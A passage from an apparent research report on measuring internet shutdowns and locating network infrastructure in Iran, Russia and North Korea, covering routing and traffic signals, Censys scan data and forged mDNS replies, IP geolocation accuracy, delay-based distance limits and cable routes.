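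Marco's observation fits the data better. Nearly all IPv6 routes disappeared, and a minority of IPv4 routes probably did too. Madory mentions that routes originated by IPM, Iran's other gateway, later returned, so some of them must have been missing. Aceto and colleagues cite a fall of about 12 percent in visible /24 blocks when TIC cut some of its foreign links. That is hard to reconcile with the 98 percent unless it covers only TIC or uses a different threshold for counting a block as visible. Either way, missing IPv4 routes can't explain why almost all traffic stopped.

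### What the pattern of failure suggests

When many independently run networks fail at the same moment, they probably depend on something in common. On 8 January, the traffic of the mobile operators MCCI and IranCell and of the telephone company TCI collapsed within the same half hour. IPinfo received replies from 488 Iranian autonomous systems in the week before the shutdown and from 47 in the week it began. The return was just as coordinated. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka sent probes from five cities around the world, and on 26 May about 430 Iranian prefixes changed state, as seen from all five, within about 18 hours.

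TIC's gateway is the obvious candidate for the shared control point, because routing data show that these operators reach the world through it. Their simultaneous failure could also be explained by an order that reached every operator at once. But providers went down one after another in 2019, and that difference makes central filtering more likely in this case. The January shutdown still took more than two hours to complete, so the authorities probably applied it in stages. The evidence identifies the operator of the filtering equipment but not its location, which may be spread across several buildings.

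A power failure can also take down many networks at once. Ohlsen compares a power cut in Tanzania in June 2026 with the government's election shutdown there in October 2025 and finds the traces nearly identical. In Iran's case, the depth of the drop helps distinguish a shutdown from a power failure. When Cuba's entire national grid failed on 16 March 2026, Cloudflare recorded that traffic fell by only about 65 percent, presumably because some sites had backup power. Iran's traffic fell by more than 99 percent while its routes stayed up, which a power failure would be unlikely to cause.

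Exceptions to a shutdown can show who has privileged access. On 9 January, four Iranian universities came back online from about 11:30 to 15:00 UTC. Madory traces their connection to IPM's network, which suggests that the authorities could control the two gateways separately. But Belson could not tell whether the restoration was intentional. From 13 January, Kentik recorded traffic to TIC's own network that rose and fell with the time of day. Little traffic normally ends there, and the daily pattern suggests human use rather than automatic processes. Madory thinks the traffic came from approved users whose connections TIC was relaying.

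During the second shutdown, in mid-April, IPinfo's census found TCI responding at about 0.3 percent of its earlier level and the broadband provider Asiatech at 1.5 percent. TIC stood at 116 percent, Shiraz University at 135 percent and the cloud company Noyan Abr Arvan at 103 percent. Heywood and Martins link this pattern to "Internet Pro", a scheme that gives selected businesses, academics and officials access to the global internet. IODA's *From War to Sovereignty* (2026) supports this link with a small rise in the use of Google Maps. The general public could by then reach Google Search through the domestic network, but not Google Maps, so the rise probably came from people with the special access.

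However, a network can stay up without being favored by the state. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found that about 98 percent of the observed paths to ArvanCloud, Noyan Abr Arvan's service, led through sites abroad, so most of its traffic never reached the Iranian filter. They also found many faked replies in university address space, though to a different kind of probe from IPinfo's pings. An observer should check the route to a network that appears to be up, and the services it offers, before concluding that the state has exempted it.

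### Outages during the airstrikes

Matching network failures to bombed headquarters in the 2026 airstrikes is a risky way to link networks to buildings, as Madory's record of individual networks shows. Pars Oil & Gas Company, a state-owned firm with its own AS number, was offline from 28 February, the day the strikes began, until 8 March. But since 11 January it had been withdrawing its own routes every evening at around 5 p.m. and announcing them again at 8 the next morning. The long outage could mean damage, but it could equally mean that nobody restored the routes, perhaps because staff had left or wanted to keep attackers out.

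The routes of the state broadcaster IRIB disappeared at 17:00 UTC on 1 March and returned at 10:00 the next day. Airstrikes had targeted IRIB, so damage is plausible, but a power cut, an emergency move to other equipment or a deliberate disconnection would leave the same gap in the routing data. The cause of an outage can also be political. Kentik recorded a drop on 15 March in the small amount of traffic that still crossed the border, which reportedly coincided with a crackdown on approved users who were sharing their access.

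Outage data is stronger evidence when the operator confirms the cause, as Amazon did for its data centers in the Gulf. From 1 and 2 March, Cloudflare measured more failed connections to Amazon's cloud regions in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, which showed when the disruption began. Amazon confirmed that drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged one in Bahrain. An Iranian or Russian operator might say nothing or deny the damage, and observers would then need satellite images or witnesses to establish the cause.

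### Russia's mobile shutdowns

Russia's recent shutdowns mostly affect mobile phones, and only in some places. The CNN report *Internet outages disrupt daily life in Russia* (Chernova and Hodge, 2026) describes months of mobile interruptions, particularly in regions near Ukraine. Officials present them as a defense against Ukrainian attacks. The Moscow Times' *In Moscow, a Week of Mobile Internet Shutdowns* (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Top10VPN that Russia had more internet disruptions in 2025 than any other country. A count of disruptions doesn't show how many people each one affected or how long it lasted, so it can't be compared directly with Iran's months of near-total blackout.

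The outages reached central Moscow on 6 March 2026, according to The Insider's *They destroyed all of Moscow’s competitive advantages*. A week later, some areas regained access to sites on a government-approved list. Residents told The Moscow Times that service varied by neighborhood and that in one district even the approved sites didn't load. In October, Meduza's *Mobile internet to be restricted in central Moscow October 27-29* (2026) reported that officials had announced daytime restrictions inside the Third Ring Road during two international summits. Wi-Fi, voice calls and exempt websites were to remain available.

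Reporters have had to rely on such announcements, residents' accounts and complaint counts. Meduza's *Moscow and St. Petersburg residents report disruptions to mobile and home internet* (2026) used Downdetector, a service that collects user complaints, to report an outage on 23 November. Complaints peaked around 8 a.m., but the cause was unknown. Complaint counts can show when a disruption happened, but not whether a fault, a filter or a withdrawn route caused it.

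Mobile shutdowns are hard to measure from abroad because operators usually put many phones behind a few shared addresses, and the phones don't answer probes. In January 2026, before Iran's shutdown, a scan found only 2,903 visible machines on MCCI's network, compared with 323,731 on TCI's. If the authorities switch off mobile data in one district of Moscow, the operator's routes stay up and its core equipment keeps answering probes. Traffic counts work better, but the loss of a few neighborhoods may not show up in an operator's national total, especially when people switch to Wi-Fi.

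Press accounts have carried speculation that the outages were rehearsals for cutting Russia off from the global internet. A developer of the VPN service Amnezia told The Insider that the authorities now seemed to be testing how the economy would work under harsh restrictions. None of these accounts includes network measurements of an isolation test. Such a test should affect fixed lines as well as phones, so probes from abroad would fail across many providers at once while domestic services continued to work. In Moscow in March, people could generally still reach the internet over Wi-Fi, which points to a mobile shutdown rather than a test of full isolation. Data centers use fixed connections, so these shutdowns reveal little about them.

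### Monitoring four blocks in North Korea

For North Korea, routing is the most useful signal. In December 2014, when the country's connection was extremely unstable, *North Korean Internet outages observed* (2014), from the California research center CAIDA, offered a public graph of the country's four prefixes with a 30-minute delay. CAIDA presented the graph as a preview of its outage detection project, which became IODA. Because North Korea has only four /24 blocks, losing one reduces its visible address space by 25 percent.

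Active probing is much less reliable in North Korea. Baltra and Heidemann (2019), in *Improving the Optics of Active Outage Detection (extended)*, note that probing detects outages accurately in most of the internet but not in blocks with few active addresses. IPinfo lists 2,312 addresses with a response rate of 1 percent, or about 23 machines. If an administrator restarted six of them, the response rate would fall by a quarter. Telescope and web traffic have a similar problem, because so few North Koreans use the global internet that one office closing for a holiday could look like an outage. None of these signals covers Kwangmyong, the domestic network.

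### Working machines that look offline

When an outside monitor pings a server in Tehran during a shutdown, the packet reaches Iran's international gateway, where a filter discards it, so the server never replies. From abroad, the server looks the same as one without power, but a customer in Isfahan can still reach it over domestic links that don't pass through the gateway. Servers that have only private addresses don't answer pings from abroad even when there is no shutdown.

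During Iran's January shutdown, the authorities at first disabled the domestic network too, so many services really were unavailable. Filterwatch, relying largely on reports from users, found that by 17 January domestic messaging platforms were back and businesses such as the ride-hailing app Snapp had resumed operations. Their servers must have been running somewhere, but IODA's probing signal didn't recover until 27 January. The telescope signal had begun a sustained rise on 24 January, so for about three days the outside world was receiving packets from Iranian devices that mostly still didn't answer pings.

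To monitor the domestic network directly, someone would have to run measurements inside Iran, which IODA warns the authorities could treat as sedition. Anonymous and colleagues rented a server inside the country, but they controlled it from abroad and lost access during the shutdown. A device that stored its measurements and sent them after the shutdown could fill part of the gap, if its owner accepted the risk and its network stayed up.

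## Internet-wide scanning: which machines answer, and which answers are false

Like an outage monitor, an internet-wide scan checks whether each address replies, but it also records what is running there, such as a website, a mail server or the login page of a router. Several companies publish or sell their results as searchable databases, so an observer can look up a country or a network operator without sending any traffic to its machines. One of them is Censys, which grew out of a research project at the University of Michigan. Its staff describe how it works in *Censys* (Durumeric, Clark and colleagues, 2025).

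### From a probe to a record

Services on a machine listen on ports, numbered channels that let one address host up to 65,536 services. Websites traditionally use port 80, or port 443 if they are encrypted. Censys sends a small packet to an address and port and waits for a reply. If one arrives, it works out which protocol the service uses and completes that protocol's opening exchange. It then stores the banner (the identifying text a service sends to anyone who connects) and, if the connection is encrypted, the certificate. The exchange matters because a firewall can reply to the first packet even when no service is behind it.

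Censys sends about 26.5 million probes a second from Chicago, Frankfurt and Hong Kong. It checks about 200 common or important ports every day, but needs about nine months to cover every port. In the meantime, it uses statistical models to choose where else to look. When Durumeric and colleagues compared the database with an independent sample, it contained 98 percent of the services on the ten busiest ports and 62 percent of those on all ports. They also set up 100 decoy servers, which Censys found in 12.3 hours on average. A new public server in Tehran would therefore probably appear in the database within a day or so, if Iran's filters let the probes through.

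Censys then adds the address's registered holder, its estimated location and the autonomous system that announces it. This information comes from registries, location databases and routing tables, not from the machine, so any errors in those sources carry over.

Censys rechecks every host at least once a day. If a host stops replying, Censys marks it as pending removal, tries again from its other sites and deletes it after 72 hours. Waiting longer would leave more dead entries in the database, but deleting sooner would remove machines that had only briefly lost their connection. In the company's own comparison, 92 percent of the services that Censys listed were still online, compared with 68 percent for its older competitor Shodan and 10 percent for the Chinese service ZoomEye.

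### Clues to the owner

A certificate ties an encryption key to one or more domain names, so a browser can check that it has reached the right site. If a server in Iran presents a certificate for a bank's domain, the bank probably uses that server. Analysts can then search Censys for other addresses that present the same certificate, which may lead to more of the bank's machines. They also link servers by their SSH keys, which identify a machine to administrators who log in remotely.

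Host names are easier to read but less reliable, because the owner of a domain can point it at any address. The names that IPinfo lists for North Korean addresses include the sites of the airline Air Koryo and the state news agency KCNA. They also include todapalabradedios.com, roughly "every word of God" in Spanish. A North Korean web server is unlikely to host that site, and the domain's owner may have entered the address by mistake.

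Management services, which administrators use to run equipment, can be more revealing because the login page often shows the make and model. In October 2024 Censys found unprotected control screens for water systems in 268 American towns and cities. The US Environmental Protection Agency then worked with the utilities to take more than 97 percent of the screens offline, so most must have been traceable to an owner. A data center might expose its cooling controls in the same way, for example through BACnet, a protocol for building equipment.

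Labels in scan databases need checking. In August 2024, Shodan listed about 46,000 BACnet services, but Durumeric and colleagues could confirm only 11,400. They confirmed 2,600 of the 216,000 services labeled as CODESYS, a type of industrial controller. Shodan had applied that label to anything on port 2455 whose reply contained the words "operating" and "system", which included hundreds of thousands of ordinary web servers.

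Even correct labels may not show who owns the building. A certificate usually identifies the tenant who runs a website, and the AS number usually identifies the network operator, but the owner may be a third company. Durumeric and colleagues write that finding the organisation behind a system accurately and at scale remains difficult.

### Scanning other people's machines

Scanners contact machines without their owners' consent, so researchers have adopted some limits. Censys does not exploit security flaws, bypass logins or try to reach devices behind network address translation (NAT), which lets many private machines share one public address. It attaches identifying names and contact details to the addresses it scans from. Operators who show they control a network can opt out for a year at a time. 39 organisations, with 0.03 percent of the address space, have done so.

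Spreading probes over time limits the load on each network. A public address receives one from Censys about every two and a half minutes. But even a valid probe can do damage, and one triggered a bug in some Juniper routers. Censys stopped that scan until Juniper had tested a fix and given its customers time to install it. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks on the internet, advises researchers to use existing data from Shodan or Censys before starting their own scan. It also points out that others have to trust the operator's claim that a scan has a harmless purpose.

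Publishing scan results can also cause harm. Durumeric and colleagues mention militaries using internet-connected devices to aim missile strikes in Ukraine, Russia and Israel, and Censys now restricts access to its data on control systems. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka's study of Iran gives results for whole networks and prefixes but no individual addresses, partly because some belonged to identifiable consumer devices. Someone looking for a particular data center needs individual addresses, but could give them to a government or the operator without publishing them.

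### The Carleton University study of Iran

Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka of Carleton University compared three kinds of data on Iran's two internet shutdowns of 2026. They used Censys's daily counts of Iranian hosts from 1 January to 30 June, with three days missing, routing snapshots from RIPE RIS, and their own probes from Istanbul, Frankfurt, Amsterdam, Singapore and New York. Turkey served as a control, because a change in Censys's methods should have affected the Turkish count too.

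Censys counted about 935,000 hosts in Iran before the first shutdown, which was normal for the previous year. The count had fallen to about 19,000 by 24 January. After service returned, it passed the old level within days and reached 3.48 million on 26 February. During the second shutdown it fell to between 10,000 and 11,000 in late March and early April. It climbed to about 3.34 million in the three weeks after service was restored on 26 May and stayed there until the end of June. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that Iran had 3.6 times as many machines online after each shutdown as before the first. Turkey's count stayed between 1.3 and 1.53 million throughout.

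Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka picked one address in each of 4,417 Iranian prefixes and tried to connect on three ports. Between 7 and 25 April, about 97 percent of the prefixes gave no reply. On 26 May, the share that could be reached rose from about 2 percent to 10.5 percent. Many of the chosen addresses probably never had a machine behind them, so the second figure probably understates how much of Iran was back online. It is still useful because the same test gave a stable result for weeks and then changed within a day. By contrast, the share of Iran's allocated prefixes announced in the routing data barely changed, from 85.9 percent on 24 May to 86.1 percent on 28 May.

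The study dates the second shutdown from 1 March, although traffic measurements show the collapse on the morning of 28 February. Censys keeps hosts in its data for up to three days after they stop replying, marked as pending removal. In the data for 28 February, only 9 percent of Iranian hosts were pending removal. A day later the figure was 99.1 percent, and 30,000 hosts were still replying. The raw count, which includes pending hosts, did not collapse until 2 March. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka interpret the smaller rise in pending hosts on 28 February as partial enforcement before the full shutdown. It seems more likely that Censys had not yet rechecked most of the hosts when it saved that day's data.

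### How the extra hosts turned out to be false

Between 5 January and 15 June, the number of visible hosts in Iran rose by 2.4 million, but the number of /24 blocks containing them rose only from 17,563 to 20,414, and the number of autonomous systems fell from 554 to 543. The average block went from 53 visible hosts to 164. If Iran had really connected 2.4 million more machines, many of them should have appeared in new parts of the address space.

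Most of the extra hosts also gave the same odd response, an empty reply on port 5353. This port belongs to mDNS, a protocol that devices such as printers use to find each other on a local network. On 15 June, 2.97 million of the 3.34 million hosts (89 percent) gave this empty reply, up from 6.7 percent in early January. The number of hosts with working web servers or remote logins stayed roughly flat.

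Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka then sent a standard mDNS query to all 256 addresses in each of 20 affected blocks. About 93 percent replied to four of the five probing locations, and 67 percent to New York, where some queries had apparently been lost. Web servers answered at only about 2 percent of the same addresses. Addresses ending in .0 or .255 normally cannot belong to a single machine, because they identify a whole network or send a message to every machine on it. The test covered 39 of these, and 31 to 37 replied, depending on the location.

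Every reply was an identical 46-byte message that repeated the question and contained no records. When the researchers asked for a random, nonexistent name, the replies stopped. A device on the path must therefore recognise the standard query and forge a reply that appears to come from the address.

The researchers place this device at Iran's international gateway. Their tests are strong evidence that the replies are fake, but weaker evidence for the location. A device that answered for every address behind the gateway should have made a similar share of addresses respond in every network, yet the hosting company Afranet grew by only 1.2 times, while the University of Tehran went from 55 visible hosts to about 21,000. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka attribute the universities' large increase to their many unused addresses, but the device may also target some networks more than others.

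The fake replies also produced apparent recoveries in the middle of the second shutdown. The host count rose from 11,000 on 6 April to 73,000 on 19 May, mostly in university networks. At the peak, the networks behind the increase returned about 26,500 empty replies on port 5353 but had only about 30 working web servers. An observer could easily have mistaken the increase for a sign that the authorities were giving universities access again.

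Subtracting the port 5353 hosts does not give the true number of machines, because a real web server can have a fake mDNS reply at the same address, and Censys counts the two as one host. Counting services that return a genuine banner, and checking some of them directly, is a better way to tell whether Iranian hosting has grown. Other countries have false hosts too. In a global test scan, Durumeric and colleagues removed 0.2 percent of the hosts because they gave nearly identical replies on more than 20 ports. Across all ports, such hosts appear to run more services than all legitimate hosts combined.

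### Which survivors were behind Iran's gateways

Some Iranian hosts kept answering throughout the shutdown. To check whether these hosts had been behind the state's filter, Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka measured the share of observed AS paths that cross Iran's gateways, TIC and IPM. They call this share the via-Iran fraction. Five networks known to be behind TIC scored about 1.00 on every date they checked, which suggests that the test works. The table shows some of the networks with hosts that Censys saw on at least 12 of 14 days between 22 March and 6 April.

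| Network | Persistent hosts | Via-Iran fraction |
|---|---|---|
| MCCI (mobile operator) | 2,484 | 1.00 |
| HostIran (hosting) | 1,228 | 1.00 |
| TCI (telephone company) | 418 | 1.00 |
| SabaIdea (online video) | 779 | 0.77 |
| ArvanCloud (cloud and content delivery) | 1,024 | 0.02 |
| SGHL1 (foreign-routed network) | 512 | 0.00 |

MCCI's hosts were behind the gateway but still reachable, so they are good candidates for equipment the authorities wanted to keep connected. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka think the hosts belonged to the core of the mobile network, not to customers.

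ArvanCloud uses anycast, in which sites in several countries announce the same addresses and traffic goes to one of the nearest, so a scanner in Frankfurt most likely reached an ArvanCloud server in Europe. The company may also have had servers in Iran at the time, but these replies are not evidence of that. Five of SabaIdea's 15 prefixes were reachable through both TIC and CDN77, a British content delivery network, and the other ten only through TIC.

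Of the 7,151 persistent hosts in the study's full list, 1,650 (23 percent) belonged to networks with a fraction close to zero. Censys had placed all of them in Iran, so anyone using the database to list Iranian data centers would have included servers that were probably in other countries. The fraction is a quick way to filter them out.

### What answers in North Korea

North Korea's public internet has only 1,024 addresses, so one person can scan all of it. *Your Friendly North Korean Network Observer*, by the pseudonymous hobbyist nknetobserver, contains scans made between December 2011 and late 2014. Three covered every port on every address, and the others covered most of the range.

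The scans found a small number of web, mail and name servers, mostly running Linux. In the latest scan, three machines used Red Star, North Korea's own version of Linux. Red Star may have replaced Red Hat, since the Red Hat machines seen in earlier scans disappeared at about the same time. One Cisco router accepted remote login attempts from anywhere on the internet. In September 2014 a Windows machine with VMware software appeared. nknetobserver thought the operators might be new to exposing virtual machines to the public internet but had probably used them on their internal network for some time. A MacBook that was online in March 2012 may have belonged to a visiting journalist. The number of visible machines changed little over the three years, and most computers seemed to be behind the network's border equipment. The published logs include individual addresses and the MacBook's name,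 which the Carleton researchers' rules would not have allowed.

Servers can also answer visitors from one country and ignore those from another. To test for this, R4yGM ran repeated scans for *North Korea Scans* from rented servers in the United States, Britain, Singapore, Germany and the Netherlands. Most of the scans covered only ports below 10,000, because trial scans had found few open ports above that.

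The network still appears tiny. In IPinfo's latest scan, 17 addresses in the country answered a ping. The named websites belong mostly to state media, ministries, trading companies and a university. A few racks could hold all of this equipment, and virtual machines would reduce the space further. The scans therefore rule out a large public hosting industry in this address range, but they cannot detect computers on Kwangmyong, the domestic network.

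### Russian networks that foreign scanners cannot reach

Foreign scanners were already missing some Russian machines before the invasion of Ukraine. In *On the Origin of Scanning* (2020), Wan, Izhikevich and colleagues scanned the internet simultaneously from Censys and from universities on five continents. In three rounds during late 2019, Censys consistently failed to reach 1.7 percent of Russia's web servers. Scans from Australia, Germany and the United States missed 0.4 percent or less, but those from Japan and Brazil missed nearly 2 percent, even though the Japanese and Brazilian universities' addresses had never been used for scanning. Wan and colleagues traced much of the gap for Japan and Brazil to blocking by Eastern European hosting companies and internet providers, but could not explain the blocking.

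Scans can miss few of a country's servers overall and still miss the government networks that matter most here. Worldwide, 40 percent of the networks that were completely closed to Censys belonged to governments. The test also missed any server that none of its scanners could reach, and it had no scanner in Russia. About 1 percent of Japanese web servers and 2 percent of Australian ones answered only a scanner in their own country, and Russia probably had some servers like this too.

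Russian networks have become harder to scan. Durumeric and colleagues note that Russia began to block foreign access after invading Ukraine in 2022. *The strange case of disappearing Russian servers* (Kopriva, 2024) describes a later change. In August 2024, the security analyst's automated alert began to report falling numbers of almost every type of Russian server on Shodan. By late November the count had been roughly stable for six weeks. Kopriva thought it unlikely that so many different servers had gone offline, and suspected that new filtering was blocking Shodan's probes.

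The sharpest drop was on port 7547, especially at Rostelecom. Internet providers use this port to manage customers' home routers remotely, so the decline probably had little to do with data centers in many cases. Kopriva thinks the providers restricted access to the port, which would be a sensible security measure in any country and does not require a national filter. The smaller drop across web, login and name servers is better evidence of broader filtering. Comparing Shodan's results with a scan from inside Russia could have confirmed such filtering, but Kopriva did not do this.

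The New Times' *Roskomnadzor plans to increase the number of complexes for blocking websites* (2025) relays a report that a center under Russia's communications regulator wants to expand its national system against denial-of-service attacks by adding a layer of filtering between operators and private companies. The stated target is malicious traffic, but the filter could easily block foreign scanners too, since they send automated connection attempts to every address. An observer who sees a Russian operator's host count fall should therefore check other scanners and traffic data before concluding that a data center has closed.

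### Why a training cluster may not appear in a scan

During AI training, chips exchange data constantly, but nearly all of this traffic stays inside the data center. Nobody outside needs to connect directly to the machines. The operator can bring in training data over a private line or on physical drives, and staff can log in through a virtual private network (VPN) at the company's head office in, say, Moscow. A scan might then find the VPN's login page at the head office but nothing at the site where the chips are.

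A cluster with its own internet connection can be just as hard to find. Thousands of machines can share one public address behind NAT, and a firewall can ignore every connection from an unapproved address. The operator could also use IPv6, which has too many addresses to scan in full. Censys mostly checks IPv6 addresses it has found through domain names, so it would probably miss a machine without a public name.

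Observers would largely depend on mistakes, such as a monitoring page left open to the internet or a revealing name in a certificate. Censys also collects certificates from public logs, so observers can find a name even when the server never answers a probe.

Machines that serve an AI model to the public have to accept connections, which makes them easier to find than machines training one. But the operator can put a content delivery network such as ArvanCloud in front of them. Users and scanners then connect to the delivery network's servers, which may be in another country, while the machines running the model accept connections only from that network.

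## Placing cables and addresses on the map

An IP address does not contain the location of the machine that uses it. The locations in scan databases come from registry records, files that operators publish about their own networks, host names, and the time replies take to arrive. An operator can write whatever it likes in a record, a file or a name. It has less control over timing, because it can delay a reply to make a machine seem farther away but can't make a signal travel faster than light.

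### What operators declare

A registry record names the organisation that holds a block of addresses and gives its postal address. RIPE NCC keeps these records for Russia and Iran, and APNIC for North Korea. *WHEREIS* (Beverly, Phokeer and Gasser, 2026) compared registrations with delay measurements and found them consistent for more than 98 percent of the blocks examined. But it located each block only to a registry's region, and RIPE NCC's region stretches from Western Europe to the Middle East and parts of Central Asia, so a block that a Tehran company used in Amsterdam would have counted as consistent. RIPE NCC and APNIC also let members use addresses outside the registry's region. An employee of one registry told the researchers that the registry checks applicants before handing out a block, but afterwards investigates only when someone complains.

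Operators can declare a more precise location in a geofeed, a file that lists a country, region and city for each address block. They publish the file online and link to it from the registry record, where location companies can find it. Gasser and Beverly (2026), in *Geoflaw*, counted more than 5,000 geofeeds covering nearly 335 million IPv4 addresses, about ten times the number an earlier study found in October 2023. Each week, 12 to 20 percent of the links failed, and about one in five of the working links led to a file with format errors. There were serious contradictions for only 3,800 of the 281,000 blocks that appeared in more than one geofeed. For example, one geofeed placed a block of 256 addresses in Singapore and another in Sydney, while a broken line in the second file probably referred to Hong Kong. The standard lets the holder of a block sign its geofeed cryptographically, but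 Gasser and Beverly found no signed files. A signature would prove only who approved the file, not that the locations were correct.

Some operators have a commercial reason to declare false locations. VPN companies sell access through servers in a chosen country, and a server in Miami labeled as Bahamian is cheaper to run than one in the Bahamas. Dowling, Martins and Donnini tested 20 VPN services for IPinfo in *Should You Trust Your VPN Location?* and found that 17 had traffic leaving from a different country than the one they advertised. Other location databases often repeated the false label. In 736 cases where IPinfo's measurements disagreed with at least one other database, the two locations were a median of about 3,100 km apart. *Not All Roads Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that 48 of 221 VPN exits in one experiment were outside the claimed country. That check also relied on IPinfo's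 data, along with delay measurements, so it only partly confirms IPinfo's result. An operator in Russia could similarly make a server in Moscow appear to be in Kazakhstan.

### How often the databases are wrong

A database's measured accuracy depends heavily on which machines researchers test. In *Lost in the Prefix*, Nabi, Bliton and colleagues (2026) checked four databases against 37,302 observations from 175 countries, using measurement devices and schools with known locations. The databases were wrong by more than 100 km for 9 to 20 percent of the observations in Europe and 53 to 61 percent of those in Asia, but they had the wrong country in fewer than 1 percent of cases. The main problem was that a database gives one location to a whole block of addresses, whose users may be spread over a large area. Errors were largest on mobile networks, with medians of 179 to 207 km, compared with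 3 to 16 km on fixed networks. MaxMind, one of the four vendors, publishes a radius within which each address should lie, but 51 percent of the observations fell outside it.

These results suggest that a database can reliably place an address in Iran, though perhaps not in a particular city such as Tehran. Tests on servers are less encouraging. *Through the Looking Glass* (Leung and Gasser, 2026) tested four database vendors on looking glasses, which are public servers that hosting companies and network operators run so that outsiders can check their connections. Three of the vendors placed the IPv4 servers in the right country only 56 to 65 percent of the time and in the right city 16 to 30 percent of the time. The fourth, IPinfo, scored 96 percent for country and 78 percent for city. Leung and Gasser work for IPinfo and used its probes to discard servers whose advertised locations were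 physically impossible, but this removed only 56 IPv4 addresses, too few to explain IPinfo's lead.

The two studies probably differ because schools and households use addresses from a local provider, while hosting companies can move a block of addresses to another country without changing its registration. The server test is therefore the better guide for data centers. Neither average can be applied directly to Russia or Iran. The closest thing to a test for Iran is the spring 2026 shutdown, when nearly a quarter of the persistent hosts that Censys placed in Iran were probably abroad. That sample overstates the usual error because servers outside Iran were more likely to stay reachable.

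Location errors can also place too many addresses in some countries and too few in others. *Leveraging Traceroute Inconsistencies to Improve IP Geolocation* (2025) examined addresses whose listed locations did not fit the measured paths. Databases had put too many of them in Britain, France and Germany and too few in China. About 1,900 of the study's corrections, or 30 percent, changed an address's listed country. The study started with suspicious cases, so the 30 percent is not a general error rate.

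Host names can help settle a disagreement, because many operators put an airport or city code in their routers' names. In *Empirically Measuring Data Localization in the EU* (2025), names confirmed the country in 255 of 433 measurements, but 206 of these were in the United States. Another 45 measurements had no name, and 83 had a name without a recognisable location. Codes can also mislead. Leung and Gasser found a router called "cr1-mct1" on the carrier GTT's network. MCT is the airport code for Muscat in Oman, but the delays showed the router was in North America.

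### How delay limits distance

Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about two thirds as fast, 200 km per millisecond, in glass fiber. If a probe receives a reply after t milliseconds, the signal has covered the distance d to the machine twice, so

2d ≤ 200t, and therefore d ≤ 100t,

with d in kilometers. The machine must be inside a circle of radius 100t around the probe. Cables rarely run straight, and routers add time, so the true distance is usually much shorter. Ye, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Constraint-Based Geolocation of Internet Hosts*, cite an earlier finding that a tighter limit of about 67t km held for all but 0.04 percent of measured paths. They nevertheless use 100t, which is the safer choice for showing that a claimed location is impossible.

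The servers falsely placed in the Bahamas show how strong this test can be at short range. One of them answered a probe in Miami in 0.27 milliseconds, so it can be at most 27 km from the probe. Nassau, the Bahamian capital, is almost 300 km from Miami.

IPinfo's page on North Korea listed three sample replies in April 2026, each involving a different address and probe. All three addresses belong to North Korea's only public network. The distances to Pyongyang are approximate and measured in a straight line.

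| Address block | Probe | Round trip | Maximum distance | Probe to Pyongyang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 175.45.178.0/24 | Guangzhou, China | 7.45 ms | 745 km | 2,100 km |
| 175.45.176.0/24 | Hong Kong | 64.24 ms | 6,424 km | 2,200 km |
| 175.45.177.0/24 | Khabarovsk, Russia | 82.34 ms | 8,234 km | 1,300 km |

If IPinfo's measurement is right, the first reply, which took 7.45 milliseconds, can't have come from Pyongyang. A signal through fiber would need at least 21 milliseconds to get there and back, and even light in a vacuum could travel only about 1,120 km each way in 7.45 milliseconds. This conflicts with IPinfo's location data, which places all its North Korean addresses in Pyongyang.

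North Korea's operator may use the address for equipment in southern China, or a device along the route may have answered in the machine's place, as happened in Iran. It's also possible that the probe isn't in Guangzhou. Measuring again from Hong Kong, about 130 km from Guangzhou, would help distinguish between these explanations. A reply within a few milliseconds would confirm that something in southern China is answering, while a reply after 60 milliseconds would cast doubt on the Guangzhou measurement.

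The other two replies are compatible with Pyongyang, but also with most of Asia. The Khabarovsk circle reaches as far as Berlin. A round trip over direct fiber between Khabarovsk and Pyongyang would take only about 13 milliseconds, so the Khabarovsk reply probably took a long detour or crossed a slow link.

IPinfo also counts more North Korean addresses than the country's own network holds. The sample address it shows for Pyongyang is outside that network, in a range registered to Cloudflare. Cloudflare publishes geofeeds for addresses that its customers' traffic appears to come from, which may explain why IPinfo places this one in Pyongyang. If so, some of the extra "North Korean" addresses are on servers in other countries.

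Ye and colleagues applied the distance limit on a larger scale. They put 42 servers in 29 countries, waited for internet scanners to contact them, and timed the scanners' replies. This worked even for machines that ignored ordinary probes, as more than half of them did. Of 113,655 addresses with a delay of 100 milliseconds or less, 6,852 (6 percent) had an impossible location in at least one of two databases. MaxMind had 6,175 of these errors and IPinfo had 1,210, with some addresses wrong in both. But the method can't test a data center that never contacts the servers.

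Finding a machine's true location is much harder than refuting a false one. With several probes, an observer can draw a circle around each and look for the area where the circles overlap. When three or four servers had timed the same scanner, Ye and colleagues typically obtained an area as large as a circle with a radius of 7,442 km. With at least 20 servers, the typical radius fell to 427 km, which is more than the distance from Tehran to Isfahan.

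Those two cities are about 340 km apart, so moving a server from one to the other could change the round-trip time by as little as 3.4 milliseconds. In measurements from Frankfurt, a different cable route or a busy router could easily hide that difference. To tell the cities apart, observers would need probes inside Iran, ideally one in each city. During a shutdown, observers abroad would have hardly any replies to time.

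### Tracing cables

Cables leave more public evidence than servers. Operators publish route maps to attract customers, and governments announce the lines they pay for. On land, companies often lay fiber along railways, roads and pipelines, where someone already has the right to dig. Border crossings are especially useful because there are so few. Satellite images may show an open trench or the small buildings that house amplifiers, but a buried cable soon becomes invisible.

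MarineLink's *Russia Starts Operation to Lay Undersea Fiber Optic Cable through Arctic* (2021) describes Russia's Polar Express, a 12,650 km cable from Teriberka on the Barents Sea to Vladivostok, operated by the state company Morsviazsputnik and planned for completion in 2026. TeleGeography's *Submarine Cable Map*, a free map by a telecommunications research company, names ten landing points, including Amderma, Dikson, Tiksi and Anadyr. A point on the map does not prove that the cable there is carrying traffic. In September 2025, Arctic.ru's *Nenets Autonomous Area connected to Arctic communications line* (2025) reported that the section between Teriberka and Amderma was still being tested.

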